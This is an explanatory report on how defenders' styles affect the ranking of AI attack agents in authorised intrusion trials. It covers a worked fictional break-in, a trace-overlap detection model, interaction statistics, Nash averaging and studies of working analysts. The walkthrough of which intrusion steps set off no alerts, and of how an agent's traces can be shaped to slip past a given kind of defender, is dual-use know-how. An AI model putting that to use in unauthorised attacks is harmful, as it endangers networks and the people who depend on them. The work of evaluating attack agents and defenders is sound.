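# Defender styles and the ranking of AI attack agents in intrusion trials

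## Defender styles and what an AI intrusion trial measures

An intrusion is an unauthorised entry into a computer network, usually for theft, sabotage or extortion. Organisations employ defenders to detect and remove intruders, and sometimes test those defenders by letting friendly attackers break in under agreed rules. Some of these attackers are now AI attack agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out intrusions by themselves. Testers can look for the most dangerous agent by running several against the same network and ranking them by how far they get.

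Most tests of AI attack agents so far have used networks without active defenders. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argued that evaluations probably now need defenders who can detect and counter an attack, because simpler exercises are too easy for current models. They added that the results will depend on the defenders' skill.

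Defenders differ in style as well as skill. Some search for intruders unprompted while others wait for an alarm, and some read network traffic while others read logs from individual machines. A trial's ranking of AI attack agents may depend on which of these kinds of defender took part. If it does, a ranking from one group of defenders is a poor guide to the danger the same agents pose to another group.

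### Where an intruder leaves traces

Larger organisations often gather their defenders in a security operations centre, or SOC. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from a US non-profit research company, describes the SOC as the focal point for detecting, analysing and responding to incidents. Much of the work is collecting and interpreting very large quantities of security records.

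A trace is any record an attacker's action leaves that a defender could notice. Network records list which machine contacted which, when, and how much data passed. Host records list what happened on a single machine, such as programs starting, files opening and people logging in. Endpoint monitoring is software on each laptop or server that collects host records and can block a suspicious program. An alert is an automatic message that monitoring software raises when a record matches a rule or departs from the usual pattern. Alerts are therefore a selection from the other records, made by criteria someone chose in advance, and add no new information about the intruder.

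Suppose an AI attack agent breaks into a fictional freight company that has three hundred machines and keeps all of these records.

| When | What the agent does | Network records | Host records | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | Gets in when a clerk opens a malicious attachment | A connection from the clerk's laptop to an address new to the company | The mail program starts a program it has never started before | One, of low priority |
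| Monday 09:05 onwards | Keeps a channel open to the laptop | Small connections to the same address, day and night | An unfamiliar program that keeps running | None |
| Monday 14:00 | Maps the network | One laptop contacts two hundred machines in ten minutes | Commands that a clerk has no reason to run | None; the company has no rule for this |
| Tuesday 11:00 | Finds an administrator's password in a shared file | One more file transfer among thousands | An entry for the opening of that file | None |
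| Wednesday 02:10 | Logs in to the customer database server | A connection between two machines that never normally exchange data | A valid administrator login at an odd hour | None; the password is correct |
| Wednesday 03:00 | Gathers customer records into one archive | Nothing, since the work stays on the server | A very large new file | None |
| Thursday 01:00 | Copies the archive out | Six gigabytes leave a server that normally sends nothing outside | The program that opened the connection | One, of high priority |

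A defender who clears every low-priority alert by the end of the day could catch the intrusion on Monday, while one with a longer queue learns of it on Thursday, as the data is leaving. A defender who reads network traffic has a good chance of catching it on Monday afternoon but none while the agent builds its archive. Host records contain traces of every step, but many look routine, and a login with the right password is odd only to someone who knows the administrator's usual hours.

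*Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes a real case to compare with the table, a friendly attack of about three months that a critical infrastructure organisation had requested. The organisation's endpoint software stopped the first malicious program that the attackers delivered through deceptive emails and raised an alert, but nobody read it. Network flow records, which log which machines contacted each other, helped the defenders find the attackers' footholds and their movement between servers. The attackers stayed unnoticed to the end in an older part of the network that had no endpoint software.

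According to MITRE's guide, endpoint data is generally more informative than network traffic for both detecting and confirming an intrusion. CISA, however, criticised its host organisation for relying too heavily on endpoint tools and building too little protection into the network. Both can be right, because endpoint records are more detailed but exist only where somebody has installed the software, and a sparse network record may be all there is for a forgotten machine.

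Defenders worldwide describe the steps of an intrusion using terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a free public catalogue of attacker behaviour. The catalogue groups techniques, the specific things attackers do, under tactics, the purposes they serve, such as moving from one machine to the next. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20, released in October 2026, has 15 tactics and 227 techniques for business networks, and 703 strategies for detecting them. The catalogue also sorts records of activity into 106 kinds, including network traffic flow, process creation and logon session creation. Researchers can use these categories to state in standard terms what an agent did and which column of the table it would fill.

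### Two contrasts of style

A defender style is the consistent way a defender divides attention and chooses actions, as distinct from how well the defender does so. If an analyst goes searching only once, on a quiet afternoon, that search is not part of the analyst's style.

Threat hunters search for intruders without waiting for an alert, while alert-driven responders respond to alarms from monitoring software. The US government's security control on threat hunting, as reproduced by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, calls hunting an active defence and contrasts it with firewalls, intrusion detection systems and platforms that collect and analyse security events. Maxam and Davis, in *An Interview Study on Third-Party Cyber Threat Hunting Processes*, describe hunters as looking for compromises that other defences have missed.

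Not all writers limit the word "hunting" to unprompted search. *Unveiling the Hunter-Gatherers* (Badva, Ramokapane and colleagues, 2024) divides hunting into a proactive kind, which starts from a hypothesis or from intelligence about attackers, and a reactive kind, which includes responding to alerts. In this report, a reactive hunter in that sense is an alert-driven responder. CISA's infrastructure assessment describes a borderline case. The defenders began what the agency calls threat hunting only after an official notice about the weakness the attackers had used, but they then searched well beyond what the notice covered. To classify defenders, researchers have to log what prompted each search as well as the search itself.

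The other contrast is between network-focused analysts, who work mainly from traffic between machines, and host-focused analysts, who work mainly from records of what happens on each machine. They differ in where they look first, before anyone knows there is an incident. A full investigation needs both kinds of evidence. In a separate assessment of a US federal agency in 2023, CISA found that defenders had to combine host logs, internal and outbound network logs, and authentication logs to understand the whole compromise. Hunters and responders can have either focus, since a hunter may search traffic or machines and a responder may prefer either kind of alarm.

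A defender's style is separate from their skill. Two analysts may find the same number of intruders in a year, one by hunting and the other by working through alerts. Two hunters may search the same records equally often, but only one may recognise the evidence of an intrusion. Skill shows in how many real intrusions a defender finds, how quickly, and with how many false alarms. A more skilled defender should make it harder for every agent to succeed, whereas a change of style may expose one agent without affecting another.

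### Role, tools and shift

Defenders with the same job title can have different styles. Badva and colleagues interviewed 22 experienced threat hunters, whose titles included SOC analyst, consultant, security engineer and manager of incident handling, and who often mixed several approaches. Hill, Maciel Paz Milani and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Threat Hunting Personas*, identified several distinct types from interviews with 20 hunters. A trial that recruited ten "threat hunters" by title would probably get people who work in quite different ways, and it would miss hunters with other titles.

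MITRE advises SOCs to take up hunting once their incident response is mature. Where SOCs follow that advice, hunters work in the better-run centres, so an unadjusted comparison of hunters and responders partly measures the quality of their centres.

The effects of an analyst's tools can also be mistaken for her preferences. An analyst whose screen shows only traffic will look network-focused whatever her inclinations. At the federal agency, CISA found that the defenders did not monitor outgoing traffic hidden in name lookups (the requests a machine makes to find an internet address), because they believed their parent body was doing so. Their daily procedures did not always include reading endpoint alerts, and the SOC could not quickly change its detection rules, because several other teams were responsible for the tools. An outsider who measured where attention went would see each of these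 as style, but each came from how the organisation had divided the work.

The time of day has a similar effect. A lone analyst at night may only have time to clear alerts, while the same person on a well-staffed day shift might hunt for threats. MITRE counts passing information from one shift to the next among a SOC's ordinary communications, and an analyst who takes over a half-finished investigation this way starts from neither a hunt nor an alert.

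Past opponents can also affect what defenders detect. The federal agency's defenders had grown used to internal red teams (friendly attackers from their own organisation) with particular methods, and CISA concluded that a new attacker with other methods got past nearly all their detections. This is weak evidence that a defender's style exposes some attackers and hides others, because it concerns a single organisation, with no defenders of another style to compare, and much of the failure to detect lay in software rules. A rule the defenders wrote from one captured tool found several similar files but nothing from the red team's six other control tools.

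### The trial and its scores

An intrusion trial with live defenders normally has a red team that attacks, a blue team that defends and a white team that referees. Under the first definition of *blue team* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, the blue team must defend over a significant period, in a representative setting, and under rules that the neutral white team helps set and monitor. The setting may be a working network or a cyber range, an isolated copy of a network used for exercises and tests.

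At the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition in April 2026, seven security veterans in a Las Vegas hotel suite spent two days attacking a network in San Antonio, partly through AI agents, while ten student teams of eight tried to stop them, according to The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026). A team lost points whenever the attackers got into its machines and stole data. An eleventh team, made up of as many as 32 AI agents from the company Anthropic, finished seventh. But two of the veterans attacked only that team while the others attacked the students, so its placing reflects differences between the attackers as well as between the defenders. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) has the same problem in its small human comparison. Of the five participants, all with experience of log analysis,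 three faced an attacker with one policy and two faced an attacker with another.

The defenders' advance knowledge also matters. Students in a contest know an attack is under way, and some who would never search unprompted at work will do so there. CISA gave the federal agency's defenders no notice. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) describes a test in which the IT staff knew of the exercise and approved flagged actions they would otherwise have stopped.

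The simplest score records whether the attacker reached the goal. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), a talk about the test networks of the British government's AI institute, contrasts older capture-the-flag exercises, where the attacker only has to find a hidden string of text, with ranges where testers check for a real effect, such as data leaving the network. A yes-or-no score doesn't show partial progress, so testers also divide the intrusion into checkpoints and count how many the agent passes. At the freight company, an agent that found the password but never used it would score four out of seven. The ranges Ghanem described assume that the attacker is already inside, so they leave out the first row of the table and anything a defender might have noticed at that step.

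Whether the defenders detected the attacker is the hardest score to define. CISA reported that its red team went undetected through the first phase at the federal agency, about five months. Yet the endpoint software had quarantined several of the team's tools, and system administrators had spent weeks investigating odd network behaviour without the SOC's knowledge. A trial needs a written rule for whether quarantined tools or staff suspicions count as detection. It also needs a count of false accusations, because a defender who declares every machine compromised will detect every attacker. Finally, it needs a referee who can watch the defenders. CISA's team had no white team to help it assess responses at the infrastructure organisation, so where its account lists no reaction to a test event, the defenders may have missed the event or not reported what they did.

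Time to detection runs from the attacker's first action to the defender's first recognition of it. At the freight company, it is seven hours for a responder who reads the first alert at four on Monday afternoon and 64 hours for one who learns of the intrusion from the last alert. An undetected run gives only a lower limit on this time, which is the length of the trial. Dropping undetected runs can reverse a ranking. Suppose the defenders catch agent A in two runs out of ten, after one hour each time, and agent B in all ten, after three hours each time. Averaged over the detected runs alone, B looks stealthier, although A went undetected in eight runs.

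The last of the usual scores is whether the defenders expelled the attacker. At the infrastructure organisation, the defenders had cut the red team back to four machines when the organisers asked them to stop and only watch, so nobody knows whether they would have expelled it. An hourly count of the machines still under the attacker's control gives more information than a yes or no. Expulsion also depends on what a defender is allowed to switch off. Fully containing the attackers there would have meant shutting down a critical server, with downtime for hundreds of systems. If a cautious manager refused to do that, the result would look like a weak defence in the scores.

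These scores can rank the same agents differently. An agent that steals the data within an hour and sets off every alarm ranks first on the goal and last on stealth. *Bounded Reasoning* (2026), a study of people in a cyber-defence game against an automated opponent, looked beyond average performance over 40 rounds. It compared performance at each stage, how the players distributed their actions, how long they took to respond, and whether they repeated a choice after it had succeeded or failed. A trial of defender styles would need to log similar details because it has to measure how defenders distribute their attention and actions, which may differ even when their final scores are identical.

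## Why the order of attackers can depend on the defender

The agent that robbed the freight company left traces in both network and host records. Another AI attack agent could steal the same files and leave most of its traces in only one. How the two agents rank can then depend on which records the defenders read, as a small model shows.

### The trace-overlap model

Call each kind of record a source. An attack leaves n(s) traces in source s, and a defender notices any one of them with probability w(s). She misses a single trace with probability 1 − w(s), and she misses all the traces in that source with that number raised to the power n(s). Multiplying the results for the different sources gives the chance that she misses everything. She detects the attack if she notices at least one trace, so

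P(detected) = 1 − ∏ (1 − w(s))^n(s)

where ∏ means "multiply over all the sources".

Work on other kinds of defence uses the same product. *Defense in Depth* (2019) multiplies an attacker's chances of escaping discovery at each of several barriers. Each chance depends on how long the attacker takes to break the barrier and how good the defender is at detecting attacks. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies sensors along the routes into a guarded site, where an intruder must get past every sensor on a route to arrive unseen.

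Suppose, using invented numbers, that agent A leaves 10 network traces and 2 host traces, while agent B leaves 2 network traces and 8 host traces. A network-focused analyst notices each network trace with probability 0.15 and each host trace with probability 0.03. For a host-focused analyst, these probabilities are reversed. The network-focused analyst misses all ten of A's network traces with probability 0.85^10, or 0.197, and both of its host traces with probability 0.97^2, or 0.941. She therefore misses all twelve traces with probability 0.185 and detects A 81% of the time. The other three detection rates are calculated the same way.

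| | Detects agent A | Detects agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Network-focused analyst | 81% | 43% |
| Host-focused analyst | 47% | 74% |

B would look much stealthier than A in a trial with only network-focused analysts, and A would look much stealthier in a trial with only host-focused analysts. If a fraction q of a mixed panel is network-focused, the panel detects A at a rate of 0.467 + 0.348q and B at a rate of 0.744 − 0.310q. These rates are equal at q = 0.42. In a panel of five with two network-focused analysts, A looks slightly stealthier, with a detection rate of 61% against 62% for B. Replacing one host-focused analyst with a network-focused one makes B look stealthier by 12 points, even though neither agent has changed.

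Taking logarithms shows when such a swap can happen. Define an agent's exposure to a defender as minus the natural logarithm of the chance that the defender misses all of the agent's traces. Each trace in source s then adds a fixed weight, a(s) = −ln(1 − w(s)), to the exposure. A leaves 8 more network traces than B and 6 fewer host traces, so A is easier to detect whenever 8 × a(network) is greater than 6 × a(host).

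In this model, if one agent leaves at least as many traces as another in every source, no defender will find it harder to detect, so the order can't reverse. Two defenders also rank the agents the same way if one's weights are all twice the other's. Skill here is the overall size of the weights and style is the ratio between them, so only a difference in style can reverse an order.

The same formula applies to threat hunters and alert-driven responders if the two sources are traces that raised an alert and traces that did not. An agent that sets off many alerts but leaves few other traces will do badly against responders, and may do better against hunters who spend their time on the traces that raised no alert.

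### When noticing one trace affects the next

Multiplying the chances is correct only if the traces are independent, meaning the defender is equally likely to notice one whether or not she missed the others. Lin and colleagues assume independence only for a fixed arrangement of sensors. If the defender picks an arrangement at random and the attacker cannot see which, the results at different sensors become correlated, because they all depend on the same hidden choice.

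An analyst's schedule can have the same effect. Suppose the network-focused analyst reads traffic on only a quarter of her shifts, but notices 60% of network traces when she does, so her average is still 15%. On her other shifts she sees no network traces, so A's ten give her no more chances to detect it than two would. Her detection rate falls from 81% to 29% for A, but only from 43% to 38% for B. The order reverses although her average attention to each source is unchanged, so a researcher who measured only those averages would rank the two attackers incorrectly.

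Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, give reasons from software reliability to expect this problem. Engineers had hoped that two programs written by separate teams, each failing once in a thousand uses, would fail together only once in a million. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that such claims are "rarely (if ever) correct", because any shared influence on the two programs makes their failures coincide more often. Similarly, an analyst's fatigue, tools and theory of what is going on affect how she reads every trace in her queue, so she may miss two traces together more often than the formula predicts. The formula can also underestimate detection, because two odd records that don't merit a second look alone may together give the intruder away.

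Using a mixed panel is also a hidden choice of this kind, as long as each run uses one analyst drawn from it. A panel with equal numbers of the two analysts detects A in 64% of runs and B in 59%. An imaginary average analyst, who notices 9% of traces in each source, would detect A in 68% and B in 61%. Averaging the analysts before running the model therefore gives the wrong rates, so a trial has to record results for each defender separately.

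### Splitting the scores into four parts

Statisticians describe a table like the one above by splitting every cell into four parts:

score = overall mean + attacker effect + defender effect + interaction

The overall mean is the average of all the cells. An attacker effect is how far that agent's average, over all defenders, lies from the overall mean, and a defender effect is the same for a defender. The interaction is whatever is left over in a cell after the first three parts. In the example, in percentage points:

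| Part | Size |
|---|---|
| Overall mean | 61.5 |
| Attacker | A is 2.6 above the mean, B is 2.6 below |
| Defender | Network-focused is 0.9 above, host-focused is 0.9 below |
| Interaction | 16.4 above for A with the network-focused analyst and B with the host-focused analyst; 16.4 below for the other two pairs |

Adding the parts for A and the network-focused analyst gives 61.5 + 2.6 + 0.9 + 16.4, which matches her 81% detection rate against A apart from rounding. The interaction accounts for 97% of the variation between the four cells, measured by squared differences from the mean. The averages alone would show two agents of nearly equal stealth and two analysts of nearly equal ability, which is true on average but doesn't describe any of the four encounters.

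*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) splits tables of AI agents' scores on test tasks in the same way, as the agent's average skill minus the task's average difficulty plus a remainder. With defenders in place of tasks, the remainder is the style-by-attacker interaction plus anything else specific to an attacker-defender pair. The averages reproduce a table exactly only when every remainder is zero. For larger tables, the paper uses singular value decomposition to break the remainder into a few simple patterns, each pairing a hidden ability of the agents with a hidden problem that some tasks pose. Here there is only one pattern, the contrast between network and host traces.

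### Wider gaps and reversed orders

An interaction can be large without changing the agents' ranking. For example, a less skilled network-focused analyst who notices 5% of network traces and 1% of host traces detects A in 41% of runs and B in 17%, a gap of 25 points. Her more skilled colleague's gap is 38 points. The gaps differ, so there is an interaction, but both analysts find A easier to detect.

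Much of that interaction comes from the choice of scale. If we measure exposure instead of percentages, A is 2.9 times as exposed as B to the weaker analyst and 3.0 times as exposed to the stronger one, so the interaction almost disappears when we compare ratios.

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, raised this problem for psychologists who measure the probability of a response but want to know about something behind it, such as memory. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate it with a drive of 100 kilometres. Going from 40 to 50 kilometres an hour saves 30 minutes, while the same increase from 60 to 70 saves about 14. They call an interaction removable if a change of scale that keeps the scores in the same order can eliminate it.

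No strictly increasing change of scale can remove a reversal. Suppose the network-focused analyst's score for A is higher than her score for B, and the host-focused analyst's score for A is lower than his score for B. A strictly increasing function always turns a larger number into a larger number, so it keeps both inequalities. *A Mathematical Theory of Ranking* (2026) gives a two-line proof of this for rankings in general. With no interaction between attacker and defender, the difference between A and B would be the same for both analysts, but after the change of scale it is still positive for the first and negative for the second.

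An interaction that no rescaling can remove doesn't always change the order of the attackers, because the reversal may be only among the defenders. If one analyst detects A in 80% of runs and B in 50%, while another detects them in 60% and 55%, no rescaling will remove the interaction, since each analyst is better against a different agent. Yet both rank the agents the same way. Wagenmakers and colleagues show that the lines in a plot of such a table cross when one factor is on the horizontal axis but not when the other is, so researchers have to draw both plots. The ranking of attack agents changes only if the lines cross in the plot with defenders on the horizontal axis and a line for each agent.

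Reversals seem to be a small minority of reported interactions. Wagenmakers and colleagues examined all 88 articles in the 2008 volume of the journal *Psychology and Aging* and found 66 statistically significant two-by-two interactions, of which only four clearly crossed or appeared to. They classed many of the rest as borderline because the lines touched at one end, often where a condition was so easy or so hard that everyone scored alike. The same thing happens in an intrusion trial if one analyst catches both agents every time, and her results then neither confirm nor contradict the agents' order against the other analyst.

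The smallest effect in a two-by-two analysis "is always uninterpretable", according to the subtitle of *Buy three but get only two*. In the example, this is the network-focused analyst's 0.9-point advantage. A suitable increasing rescaling could erase it, so the table gives no good reason to call her the better defender. The attacker and interaction effects in the example keep their signs under every such rescaling.

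Ignoring all the widening interactions on these grounds would be a mistake. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, warn that accepting only reversals as evidence would mean overlooking important cases. In one lung cancer study they discuss, smoking multiplied the risk by 21.7, exposure to asbestos by 10.2, and the two together by 43.1. That is far less than the 221 expected from multiplying the separate risks and a little more than the 31 expected from adding them. Whether there is an interaction depends on the scale, but anyone planning a health programme wants to know how many extra people fall ill, so adding is the natural scale for them. Likewise, a company cares how many intrusions go undetected. If changing its defenders' style widened the gap between two agents from 5 points to 40, that would matter to the company whatever happened on a logarithmic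 scale.

Rescaling is also a limited test because it preserves the agents' order against a single defender but not necessarily their order on a panel's average. The two agents tie on average detection when 42% of the panel is network-focused, but they tie on average exposure at 40%. Data stolen is a different measure, not a rescaling of detection, so switching to it may reorder the agents even against a single defender.

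### Cycles and Nash averaging

If detecting an agent in more than half of the runs counts as beating it, the example contains a cycle. The network-focused analyst beats A, A beats the host-focused analyst, the host-focused analyst beats B, and B beats the network-focused analyst. No single ranking by strength can fit these results, because it would have to put the network-focused analyst above herself. Such results are called non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors.

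Such cycles occur among real game-playing programs. Balduzzi and colleagues compared the Go program Zen with two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one built around a network that judges positions and the other around a network that suggests moves. The position-judging version beat the move-suggesting version in 70% of games, the move-suggesting version beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the position-judging version in 60%. Elo ratings, the chess system that gives each player a single number, predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Adding two numbers per player to describe its style gave the right favourite in all three.

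Cycles also appear when the two sides can adapt. Lin and colleagues prove this with one perfect sensor and two routes. If the sensor is on the first route, the attacker prefers the second. The defender then does better by moving the sensor to the second route, and the attacker does better by switching back to the first. No pair of fixed choices is stable, although a stable pair of randomized strategies always exists.

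Nash averaging, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed, uses such mixtures to rate the players. Imagine two people looking at the table of results. One chooses the attacking agent and wants to avoid detection; the other chooses the defender and wants to detect the attack. Each can choose at random in any proportions. At a Nash equilibrium, neither can do better by changing only their own proportions. In the example, the second person chooses the network-focused analyst 42% of the time, which is the panel's tie point, where the two agents are equally good choices. With any other proportion, the first person could do better by always choosing the agent that is caught less often. The first person chooses A 47% of the time. Each agent's rating is its average score against the equilibrium mixture of defenders. That mixture detects both agents 61% of the time, so they tie.

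Nash averaging is attractive because copies of a task or an analyst don't distort it, as they can a plain average. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example with three agents and three tasks, where the agents average 86, 85 and 84. Adding a fourth task that is a slight variant of the third puts the last agent first and the first agent last. Adding a similar analyst can also reverse a ranking. With one analyst of each style, B looks stealthier than A, at 59% detection against 64%. With a second host-focused analyst, the plain averages become 64% for B and 58% for A, so A looks stealthier. Under Nash averaging, the two host-focused analysts share the weight that the first one had, and the agents still tie.

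Duplicates among the attackers can also affect the ranking, and several AI attack agents may run on the same language model. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes simulations that added eight near copies to a field of eight agents. With the copies included, the rating methods generally made larger errors in ranking the original eight.

Balduzzi and colleagues also applied Nash averaging to published results for 20 players, one of them human, on 54 Atari games. Researchers had reported that programs outperformed humans on these games, but under Nash averaging the human tied for first. Balduzzi and colleagues inferred that the collection contained too many games that suited the programs.

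Nash averaging has drawbacks that its inventors acknowledge. It takes control away from the user, it can only find differences that the chosen players reveal, and a small change in the data can greatly change the equilibrium. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) adds that the method may base its ratings on only a few tasks even when data on many exist, and that users can't give important tasks more weight. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) points out that Nash averaging is defined only for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A score based only on detection fits that description, but one that also counts false accusations doesn't, because they hurt the defender without necessarily helping the attacker.

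For intrusion trials, the most serious objection to Nash averaging is that it doesn't weight defenders by how common they are. Suppose nine in ten of a company's analysts are host-focused. They will detect A in 50% of runs and B in 71%, so the company should worry more about A. Nash averaging would rate the agents as equals, because it uses the least favourable mixture of defenders instead of the company's own. It is a reasonable way to summarise results when nobody knows who will be defending. Otherwise, the full table, weighted by the defenders an organisation has, is more useful.

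### Whether one dimension of skill is enough

One possible objection is that competent organisations watch everything. In the model, a defender who gives network and host traces equal weight ranks agents only by their total number of traces. A leaves 12 and B leaves 10, so every such defender, novice or expert, finds A easier to detect. One number for each agent and one for each defender is then enough.

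A team can detect A and B at similar rates even if each of its members is better at detecting one of them. If the network-focused and host-focused analysts watch the same run and miss things independently, together they detect A 90% of the time and B 85%. Two network-focused analysts would detect A 97% of the time but B only 68%. Littlewood and Strigini recommend this kind of mixture for defences in general, with each layer strongest against the threats most likely to get through the others. Their warning against assuming independence applies here too, since two analysts in one office will tend to miss some of the same things.

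Evidence from other fields gives some support to the view that the order of attackers doesn't depend on the defender. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) examined AI models' scores on a range of benchmarks (standard tests) and found that a single underlying factor accounted for 79.4% of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts the figure at 90% for a core set of five benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that one capability number per model predicts benchmark scores well. If attack agents are like this, the better model may be stealthier against every defender.

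But even with a common factor of that size, closely ranked models can swap places, and the *Rosetta Stone* paper acknowledges that one model may be better at coding and another at understanding images. The factor's share may also change as models specialise. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) cites an analysis by Krakauer of 39 models on 14 benchmarks, in which the leading factor explained as much as 92% of the variation up to early 2024, then fell to about 64% once models specialised for reasoning appeared. These figures all measure what models can do, not where their attacks leave traces, which could differ greatly between two equally capable agents.

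Games offer a closer parallel, because one player's result depends on the other's style. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that many games are shaped like a top, where height is overall strength and width is the number of cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *JiangJun* (2023) found this shape in Chinese chess, with fewer cycles towards the top and bottom of the ratings. If intrusion is similar, style should matter most between middling opponents and less when both sides are very good.

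The trace-overlap model gives a partly similar result. If the two analysts are much more skilled, so that each notices 50% of traces in her favoured source and 30% in the other, the network-focused analyst detects A in 99.95% of runs and B in 98.6%, while the host-focused analyst detects A in 99.3% and B in 99.8%. The order still reverses, but a trial of any ordinary size would record only detections and show no difference between the attackers. The reversal no longer matters to an organisation that cares only whether it eventually catches intruders, though it could still matter for how quickly it catches them.

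This depends on the agents leaving ten or twelve traces. The same skilled network-focused analyst succeeds 75% of the time against an agent that leaves only two network traces, and 51% of the time against one that leaves only two host traces. The host-focused analyst's rates are the reverse, so the ranking again depends on the defender's style. A defender's strength depends on how much the attacker leaves for her to notice, and unwatched machines, like the ones without endpoint software in CISA's infrastructure assessment, reduce that further.

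## What studies of working analysts show about defender styles

Applying the trace-overlap model to real defenders requires knowing how likely each one is to notice a trace in each kind of record. Field studies don't provide those probabilities. Researchers have mostly asked analysts to describe their work, and sometimes watched them do it. These studies are still the best evidence on whether and why working defenders look in different places.

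### Interviews with threat hunters

Badva and colleagues interviewed each of their 22 hunters for 40 to 75 minutes and sorted what they described into three approaches. Seventeen used an approach the researchers called use-case hunting, imagining a particular attack and looking for evidence of it. Seven hunted from intelligence, searching for file names, internet addresses and other marks of attacks that someone else had reported. Six hunted at random, following a hunch or something odd that turned up during other work. Some hunters used more than one approach, so the counts add up to 30.

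Use-case hunters often write a rule and investigate whatever triggers it, which makes hunting hard to separate from responding. An analyst who writes a rule to test an idea is hunting, but a colleague who investigates an alert from that rule a month later is an alert-driven responder.

A single team can do both kinds of work at once. Maxam and Davis interviewed 11 people from hunting teams in the US Department of Homeland Security, four of them leaders, four team leads and three analysts. The teams visit other organisations' networks for one to four weeks. During a visit, the team lead assigns some members to read through records by hand for suspicious behaviour and others to sort alerts. Both jobs use host and network data. An earlier model of US Army cyber teams had treated host analysis and network analysis as separate tasks, but most of these interviewees did not think of them as separate.

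Seven of the 11 interviewees had found an intruder on a mission, and none of the detections they described came from the alerts. One interviewee guessed that alerts and intelligence accounted for about a tenth of detections. These accounts may overstate the advantage of hunting over alerts, because the teams visit networks whose own SOCs may already have run similar alerts, so the intruders that alerts could catch had probably gone. Maxam and Davis mention this possibility, along with human error and missing rules. One of the two researchers had also worked as a hunter for the department and knew six of the interviewees as colleagues, which helped with access but may have influenced the answers.

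Hill (2024), in *Cyberspace Vigilante or Security Sleuth*, came closer to measuring style. For this master's thesis, she interviewed 20 hunters and rated 17 of them on 11 four-point scales, including proactive to reactive, fixed procedure to following leads, intuition to analysis, and a single tool to ten or more. Hill compared the hunters pair by pair, grouped similar ones and concluded that "strong patterns did not emerge". She also presented four hunter personas, but exaggerated some of their features to make them distinct. When she later asked her interviewees which persona they most resembled, only five answered, and four of them chose the same one.

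Hill highlighted pairs of hunters with identical ratings on six or more of the 11 scales, but chance alone would produce some of these. If the ratings were random and evenly spread, two hunters would match on any one scale a quarter of the time, and on six or more scales 3.4% of the time. Seventeen hunters form 136 pairs, so between four and five pairs would match this closely by chance, on average. Ratings bunched at one end of a scale would produce even more. Hunters probably differ in all these ways, but the interviews provide little evidence that they fall into a few natural types.

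### Watching analysts work

Interviews record only what people remember and are willing to tell, so D'Amico, Whitley and colleagues observed analysts as well as interviewing them. Their paper, *Achieving cyber defense situational awareness* (2005), covers 41 analysts in seven organisations, some in the US Department of Defense and some in industry. They used cognitive task analysis, which breaks a job into steps and identifies what a person has to notice, know and decide at each one.

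D'Amico and Whitley (2008), in *The real work of computer network defense analysts*, reported on the same kind of analysis for the Department of Defense, covering analysts' goals, decisions, data sources and tools. They distinguished six analysis roles, including triage, the first sorting of incoming alerts and records. A triage analyst's job is to work from alerts, so she would look alert-driven in any log of her behaviour. The purpose of the research was to design better visual displays, so it describes what each role requires and doesn't compare people in the same role.

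Analysts in the same role can still differ in style. Monitoring software collects the records and groups some of the alerts, but analysts have to filter what remains and link events that happened at different times or on different machines. Suppose two triage analysts at the freight company both open Monday's low-priority alert. One filters the network traffic for the outside address that the clerk's laptop contacted and finds small connections that continue day and night. The other lists the programs on the laptop and finds an unfamiliar one that keeps running. Both catch the intruder, but if the agent had run on a machine with no endpoint software, only the first analyst would have found anything.

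*Fuzzy to Clear* (2024) is an observational study that models how threat hunters build and refine a mental model, or working picture of what is happening on a network, during a session. A hunter's picture at one moment affects where she looks next, so two hunters who start with the same habits can end up reading different records. This picture is also hard to log, because a record of searches would miss notes like those Hill's interviewees kept on paper and whiteboards to support their memory.

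### How intrusions come to light

*M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives figures on how organisations first learned of the targeted attacks that Mandiant, an incident-response company that Google owns, investigated in 2025. These figures come from real break-ins, but they may not be a better way to compare hunters with responders.

| First sign of the intrusion | All investigations | Ransomware cases |
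|---|---|---|
| The organisation found it | 52% | 41% |
| An outside party told the organisation | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker told the organisation | 14% | 44% |

The share that organisations found for themselves rose from 43% in 2024. Mandiant also reports that median dwell time, the number of days an intruder is present before anyone detects it, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was nine days when the organisation discovered the intruder itself and 25 days when an outsider did. For espionage, and for North Korean workers who had obtained remote IT jobs, it was 122 days.

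These figures can't show whether hunters or alert-driven responders do better. The category of intrusions that organisations detected internally includes those found through alerts, hunts and presumably occasional reports from staff who noticed something strange. Even with separate figures for hunts and alerts, a comparison would be unfair, because hunters get the cases that alerts missed.

An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose 100 intruders break into a group of companies in one year. Alerts expose 70 of them after five days on average. Hunters find 12 of the remaining 30 after 60 days on average, and nobody finds the other 18. In the published figures, alerts would account for 85% of the 82 discoveries and hunters would appear twelve times slower, even though the hunters found only intruders that the alerts had missed. The hunters might also have found many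 of the 70 if they had searched first, but the figures can't show whether they would have.

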